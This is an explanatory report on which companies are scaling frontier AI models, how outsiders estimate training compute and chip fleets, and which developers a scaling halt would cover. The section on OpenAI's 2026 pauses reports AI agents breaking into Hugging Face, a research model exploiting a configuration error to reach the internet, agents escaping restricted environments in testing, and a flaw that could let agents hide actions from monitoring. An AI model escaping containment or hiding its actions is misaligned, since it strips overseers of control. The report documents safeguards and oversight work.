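# Which companies are scaling frontier AI models, and which of them a halt would cover in each country

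## What scaling is and how outsiders measure it

Scaling means training successive models with more computing power to make them more capable. It has driven much of the progress since 2020 in large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months according to its dashboard *Trends in AI*. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run.

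A halt on scaling would forbid companies from training models beyond a stated limit. To work out which companies it would cover, we need to know what each one is training, and the leading developers publish less about that than they did a few years ago. Most of what the public knows comes from outside estimates, many of them by Epoch.

Companies keep buying more compute because language models improve predictably as training compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured this by training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, fell as a power of the training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. A company that wants steady gains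 has to multiply its compute rather than add a fixed amount each year. The pattern held over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, though it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

### Three places to spend computing power

Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the compute. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicting each next token and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the score on each attempt determines how its parameters change. Developers call this stage and some others post-training. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters.

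A company can improve performance in any of the three. It can pre-train a larger model on more text, generate more attempts at more tasks in reinforcement learning, or let the model write a longer chain of reasoning at inference before it answers. The compute used at inference grows with the length of that reasoning. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a figure of about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Longer reasoning is not strictly scaling, since it trains nothing, and a halt on training runs would still allow it. A rule drafted with pre-training in mind could also miss reinforcement learning.

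### A rule of thumb for training compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D, using a rule from Kaplan and colleagues. The forward pass, in which the model processes the data, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N operations, for each token. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and about 6 × N × D for the whole run.

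Mixture-of-experts models need one adjustment. Part of such a model consists of separate blocks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N then has to be the number of active parameters, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the emissions from AI training, counts as the shared parameters plus those of the experts selected for the token. Take DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives it 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of pre-training:

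6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute. Generating each token in an attempt takes about 2N operations, before any learning from it, and an outsider can calculate the total only if the developer discloses the number of attempts.

The European Commission uses the same calculation. In one of its examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU method also includes a second calculation for cases where the hardware is better known than the data. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical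 paper on a family of fairly small models, shows this calculation for one training stage, in which 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 per cent of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, for a total of 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

Utilisation is the weak point in these estimates. The developers' own estimate for the larger Thomson model was about 2.2 times higher with utilisation values from the smaller model's training than with a flat 30 per cent.

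The hardware formula also gives a rough idea of how many chips a frontier run needs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes about 10^15 FLOP per second for one Nvidia H100 chip at 16-bit precision, utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, and a run of 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 29,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

### Counting training runs

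The most direct evidence that a company is scaling is the training compute of the models it has released. Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To compile it, Epoch reviewed the releases of companies with enough hardware to train such a model, then searched leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored as well as known large ones. By June 2025 it had found 33 models from twelve developers. The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023, and developers released about two a month during 2024. Epoch had not raised the number by November 2026, and its list omits GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the true total is at least 33 and probably well above that.

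The list is also much less reliable for some companies than for others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for all ten of the 33 entries that Epoch grades as speculative and none of the nine it grades as high-precision. Where a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's results. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch does not use it on reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use at inference. Epoch also names 22 further models that it believes fall below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it.

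Errors of this size matter most when a model is close to a legal limit. Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it passed 10^26. Epoch lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the LessWrong discussion puts it at 100 to 200 times DeepSeek's pre-training compute, or 3 to 6 × 10^26. A limit of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 only if the LessWrong estimate is right.

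No public estimate of training compute, from a developer or from Epoch, has turned up for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1, all closed frontier models of 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, assuming that some 200,000 H100s' worth of chips ran for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. The guess rests on how much hardware a company could plausibly have given to one run, and no disclosed fact about the run supports it.

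In September 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of five times a year would have raised the record to around 3 × 10^27 by then. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped disclosing their largest runs. Secrecy is surely part of the explanation. In a discussion of Epoch's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the institute's staff pointed to how little compute data exists for recent closed models.

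### What counts as frontier, and how many models a fixed limit catches

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. The cutoff was the top five until at least April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models*. Under either cutoff, the compute needed to qualify rises as training runs grow, while a compute threshold written into law stays fixed unless the legislature changes it.

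Epoch's 2025 projection has a median scenario of about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, around 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. It extrapolates from spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models per year, and how close other models come to the largest in compute. If investment levels off at a $30 billion cluster, the 2030 count drops to 61. If investment climbs to a trillion dollars and spreads over many developers, the count reaches 528. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP delays the first models by about a year, but the median count still passes 100 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separately forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

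These are counts of models, but a halt would apply to companies. Epoch counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry, though a regulator might count them as two. It left the number of developers to future work. In its median scenario, only 11 of the notable models it expects for 2030 come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. This suggests that a limit that moves with the frontier could keep covering only a few companies, while a fixed limit could come to cover dozens. The figure projected for early 2026 is hard to check because the same disclosures are missing.

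### GPT-5 and the smaller run

More training compute does not always mean a better model. Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT series took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

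Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to more effective post-training and a shortage of time. Most language models had received about a hundred times more pre-training than post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made post-training more effective, so that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, at a tiny fraction of the price. In Epoch's illustration, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, but could now get equal performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more training data than it had time for while Anthropic was ahead on coding.

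A cap between the two models' compute would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger GPT-5 through.

Epoch did not expect the exception to last. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, and that each further tripling of post-training would then nearly triple total training compute. In September 2025, its best guess was that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but there is no compute figure to check that guess against.

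The comparison also depends on what goes into the total. Epoch counted only the final training run. Its rough figures for OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. When a large model writes synthetic training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller model's total, and Epoch leaves the question open. A law with a compute threshold has to specify whether that compute counts, or developers will decide for themselves.

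### Counting chips

Developers can hide their training runs more easily than their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chip fleets used by five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It starts from the electrical power a developer says it uses, where the developer has disclosed this, and fills the gaps from financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large data centres. It then converts the results into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. On this measure, OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

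Growth like that shows that a company could do larger training runs, but not that it is doing them. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. According to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of the company's compute a year earlier went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs and inference. At the end of 2025, each of the five fleets had at least twenty times the roughly 29,000 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, so fleet size does little to distinguish the companies at that level.

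The estimates are also imprecise. Google and Meta each run a single fleet of chips for their AI laboratories, their other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Outsiders can only guess how each fleet is divided, so Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Converting chips into H100-equivalents also hides differences between them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. None of the five developers is Chinese.

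A halt on the five developers would probably leave more than half of the world's AI chips with others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* tentatively estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably accounted for less than half.

### Scoring capability

Outsiders can also measure what the models can do instead of measuring the inputs. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number per model. A single benchmark soon stops separating the best models, because their scores get close to 100 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models that have been tested on several of them. Each model gets a capability value,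 and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which is at 50 per cent where capability equals difficulty. Epoch fits all these values at once to the whole table of scores.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, with 166 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162.

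A two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress at the current rate, and it may not be real. The intervals in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* are around seven or eight points wide for some models of late 2025. The order also changes with the subject. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra 167 to 164. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. That would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

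Epoch treats a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on its index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the index's modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, much as with IQ, and that a trend in the index may come partly from how people build benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index scores, funded the Rosetta Stone paper, and some of its researchers collaborated on it, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

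The main problem with using the ECI for a halt is that it contains no information about compute. A rising score is equally consistent with a larger training run, better algorithms, longer reasoning at inference, or distillation, which means training on the outputs of another developer's stronger model. Published estimates of algorithmic progress alone range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so a developer that never enlarged its training runs could still raise its score. The index can show which developers are near the frontier, but identifying which of them are scaling also requires evidence about compute.

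### Developer, chip owner, chip maker and state

A halt order would most obviously go to the developer, which plans the training run and can cancel it. But developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and a rule could require these chip owners to refuse a customer's run above the limit.

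An order banning chip makers from selling AI chips would work more slowly, because chips already installed would keep running. It would still block large shipments: Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The country where the chips are located has the most physical means of enforcing a halt, since it can send inspectors or cut the power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of, is in Memphis, Tennessee, so American authorities can take these steps there regardless of who rents the capacity.

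One company can hold several of these roles. Google develops models, owns data centres and designs its own chips. SpaceXAI trains its own models and also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an order to it as a chip owner would also affect two of its competitors.

Country statistics need careful reading for the same reason. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns a model to the country of its researchers' institutions, and a model with authors in two countries counts for both. Epoch's table lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither shows where the chips were during training, which a government would need to know to stop a training run on its own soil.

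## Developers in the United States

The five developers with the largest known chip fleets are all American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind is the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the frontier AI division of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. SpaceXAI makes Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of them was using at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together:

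| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI has the highest median, but its interval lies inside Google DeepMind's, so either company could have had the larger fleet. Epoch is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and it thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

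The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working AI compute at about 16 million H100e if data centres take three months to install the chips they buy, and about 12 million if they take six. The five would have had 38 per cent of the total with the shorter delay and 51 per cent with the longer one. Epoch's view that they probably had less than half therefore depends on installation being fairly quick.

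### From electricity to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Inferring a fleet from electrical power or spending depends on several quantities that outsiders don't know exactly, such as the mix of chip generations. Epoch gives each unknown a range of plausible values and draws from those ranges many times by computer, and each draw gives one possible fleet. The median in the table is the middle of these results, and the interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Epoch acknowledges that the ranges involve some guesswork.

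The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch combines that figure with the power needs of Nvidia's chips and servers to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. It gets a broadly similar estimate by taking the $16 billion that media reports say OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025 and dividing it by plausible hourly prices.

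An internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 1.3 million H100e, not far above Epoch's median. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly only a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's, which points to a smaller fleet than these estimates, though Epoch suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen steeply late in the year.

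SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which together held about 550,000 H100e.

It is harder to estimate how much of their compute Google and Meta use for their frontier models. Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100 chips at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal uses, such as the recommender systems that choose what to show each user. But some of the cloud half runs Gemini for business customers, and Epoch counts that towards DeepMind. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total.

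Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, it split its chips evenly between frontier AI and the recommender systems behind its advertising and feeds. Later that year Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The estimated split may therefore have been out of date by December.

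OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Including them might raise the figure by about 25 per cent. This matters little for a halt on training, because OpenAI doesn't control those chips and could not easily use them for training.

### Growth since 2023

OpenAI is also the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its power capacity roughly tripled each year, while Epoch's estimate of its computing power roughly quadrupled, from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then to 1.7 million. Newer chips account for the difference. These figures imply about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e in 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts in 2025. A regulator that tracked only electricity use would therefore underestimate the growth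 in computing power.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. Internally, OpenAI forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of power for 2027. Epoch calculates that if this means 12 GW by the end of that year, growth in the company's power would slow only slightly, to about 2.5 times a year.

Anthropic spends less on compute than OpenAI, but its spending is growing faster. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that Anthropic's compute spending was rising about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That is roughly four-fifths of the $12.5 billion that OpenAI would spend in an average quarter under its $50 billion plan.

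Some of that money pays for inference. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and serving the new customers takes chips. No published figure shows whether its training compute has grown faster or more slowly than its spending.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) took Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in its compute. The supply of chips may limit growth sooner. In its May analysis, Epoch imagined that OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production. Epoch offers this as an illustration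 rather than a forecast, but if it came true, a halt order to those two companies would cover most of the world's AI compute.

The December 2025 table is out of date in at least one respect. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The contract covers about half as much capacity as SpaceXAI's fleet in the table. SpaceXAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e.

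### The latest models

Three of the five released a new leading model in November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects. Google put Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, on general release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before Carbon, so on about 9 November, according to a Romanian news report, Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, cel mai puternic model AI al companiei*.

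SpaceXAI's latest model appears to be Grok 4.7, though the evidence is a passing mention in CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. We found no announcement from autumn 2026 of a new Meta frontier model.

The leading models have similar scores. On the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Carbon 60, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). But OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps.

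We found no estimates of training compute for these models either. Outsiders can't tell from the version number whether OpenAI pre-trained a new model for GPT-6.2 or did more reinforcement learning on an existing one.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first stop followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company was also finding early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out cyberattacks classified as critical under OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

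Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

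The new safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the monitored work. Chips used for monitoring are not available for larger runs, though a company whose fleet quadruples every year can spare them fairly easily.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the 11-day pause, it had AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

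OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For three weeks, outsiders relying on the company's announcements would have thought its most advanced training was still paused. In the same week, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A government enforcing a halt would need better access than the public or these evaluators had.

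### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic had also paused some training by early September (Fortune, 2026). It went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the aim was to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei stressed that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

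UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is continuing research and development on a smaller scale during the delay, and may extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Moving people off those teams slows a company's development somewhat, even if its chips keep running.

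Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model in research on making future models more capable. The wait does not limit the size of a training run.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points. That is slightly less than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and smaller than the uncertainty in many models' scores. Anthropic could temporarily lose its place at the top of a leaderboard because of the delay, but it would hardly fall out of the frontier group.

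Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not present the delay as a step towards a halt.

OpenAI's August measures applied to reinforcement learning, while Anthropic postponed pre-training. A halt that counted only pre-training compute would have covered the run Anthropic postponed but not the large run OpenAI had on hold. Neither company tied its decision to an amount of training compute, and each decided for itself when to resume.

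Anthropic's January run is also the only upcoming pre-training run at any of the five that has an announced start date. If a halt took effect before then and set a limit below the run's size, Anthropic would have to cancel or shrink the run. Nobody outside the company knows how large it will be.

### Google, SpaceXAI and Meta

Google released new models throughout the autumn, with no known announcement of a training pause. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Argon, the first model in the Gemini 4 family, on 30 September, and Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October. Carbon followed on 28 October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as Google's strongest model. Only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use Carbon at first, but Google extended access to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu,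 *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Google released two lighter models, Hydrogen and Neon, on 12 and 18 November.

The number of models Google releases is a poor guide to the number of large training runs it carries out. Google released four models in seven weeks, but it adapted Neon directly from Carbon, so Epoch's counting rules would probably treat those two as one model. Hydrogen, which Google built for speed, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index at its high reasoning setting, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI*. Argon, which Google had presented as a frontier model six weeks earlier, scored 50. Google has not disclosed whether the one-point gain came from more compute.

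The releases also give little evidence about Google's training in December, because Google finished training these models before releasing them. Whether it has since started pre-training a successor is not public. Given the size of its fleet, Google is very likely training something large.

Grok 4's record training run is strong evidence that SpaceXAI has scaled in the past, but the evidence for later runs is weaker. SpaceXAI's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic could mean that it needed fewer chips for its own models, or that Anthropic offered a very high price. Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual rate. The planned expansion of Colossus 2 would more than replace the lost capacity, but SpaceXAI also rents chips to Google and could rent out the new chips too.

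Almost all the evidence on Meta concerns hardware and spending. No public statement by Meta or SpaceXAI about their current training has been found.

### Smaller American developers

Six other American companies have enough money or chips to train frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon are the hardest to judge, because they buy huge numbers of AI chips but other developers use most of them. Epoch wrote in May that it knew little about the size of the two companies' in-house frontier efforts, and that these efforts might already have a lot of compute.

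In August 2025 Microsoft said that it had trained its own language model, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 H100s. It did not say how long the training took, but a 100-day run at 40 per cent utilisation would have come to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of 10^26. Amazon introduced its Nova family of models in December 2024 but did not publish the number of parameters or training tokens, so their training compute cannot be calculated in the usual way.

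Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that the others use, also trains models and publishes far more about them. Its Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, has 340 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens:

6 × (340 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Nvidia had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2024, but one large model isn't evidence that a company is scaling. This applies to Microsoft too.

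The 2025 evidence on the three startups is mostly about funding. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a model. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that summer. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt other companies' open-weight models. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 and said it would use the money to train open-weight frontier models. Any of the three may have started large training runs since.

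A startup with $2 billion could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP within months of deciding to do one. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16 billion for a fleet that averaged around a million H100 equivalents, or about $2 per H100 equivalent per hour. At that price, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s would cost about $140 million. A startup would probably pay more per hour, and it would need several times the $140 million for experiments and staff.

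## Developers in China

At least ten Chinese companies train large general-purpose models. Some publish figures that the leading American developers keep secret. DeepSeek, for example, reports how many active parameters its models have and how many tokens they were trained on, so anyone can work out the pre-training compute. The biggest Chinese technology groups disclose less about their largest models.

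Five of the ten run their own cloud businesses. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao. Tencent makes Hunyuan, and Baidu makes Ernie. Huawei makes the Pangu models and also designs the Ascend AI chips, a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. These five companies can train models on their own hardware and pay for both from advertising, shopping or equipment sales. Xiaomi can also pay for its MiMo models from its other businesses, which include phones and cars.

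Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups that mostly rent computing power. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. A government could block training runs by start-ups through their cloud providers, but Alibaba and ByteDance are their own cloud providers. DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou attached to a hedge fund, which makes it harder to classify.

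The list would be longer if a halt also covered video models. Kuaishou, a video platform, makes a video generator called Kling, and ByteDance makes one called Seedance. Epoch AI thinks training each model probably took less than 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out that it took more.

### DeepSeek, just below 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with open weights. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

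6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than twice the figure for DeepSeek-R1-0528, and only 3 per cent short of the EU's 10^25 level.

Post-training probably took V4-Pro's total training compute above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for several fields, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. The total exceeds the threshold if all these steps together took more than about 3 per cent of the pre-training compute. A regulator might reach a different total, depending on whether it counts the specialists' training towards the final model.

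DeepSeek's next model went the other way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, also with open weights, which DeepSeek pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads in a prompt and 16 billion for each token it writes. During training the model has to predict every token, so 16 billion is probably the right number for the formula:

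6 × (16 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than half of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, yet DeepSeek reports that the two models have comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability before post-training. This comparison is based largely on DeepSeek's own tests. If it is accurate, DeepSeek moved further below the EU level without making its model worse.

DeepSeek intends to keep scaling and calls V4.1-Flash "a new starting point for our continued scaling efforts". A successor with as many active parameters as V4-Pro and as many training tokens as V4.1-Flash would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training alone.

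### Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Each expert layer has 896 experts and sends a token to 16 of them, plus two that process every token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the company's model from a year earlier, which had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training K3 therefore takes more than three times as much compute per token as K2 did.

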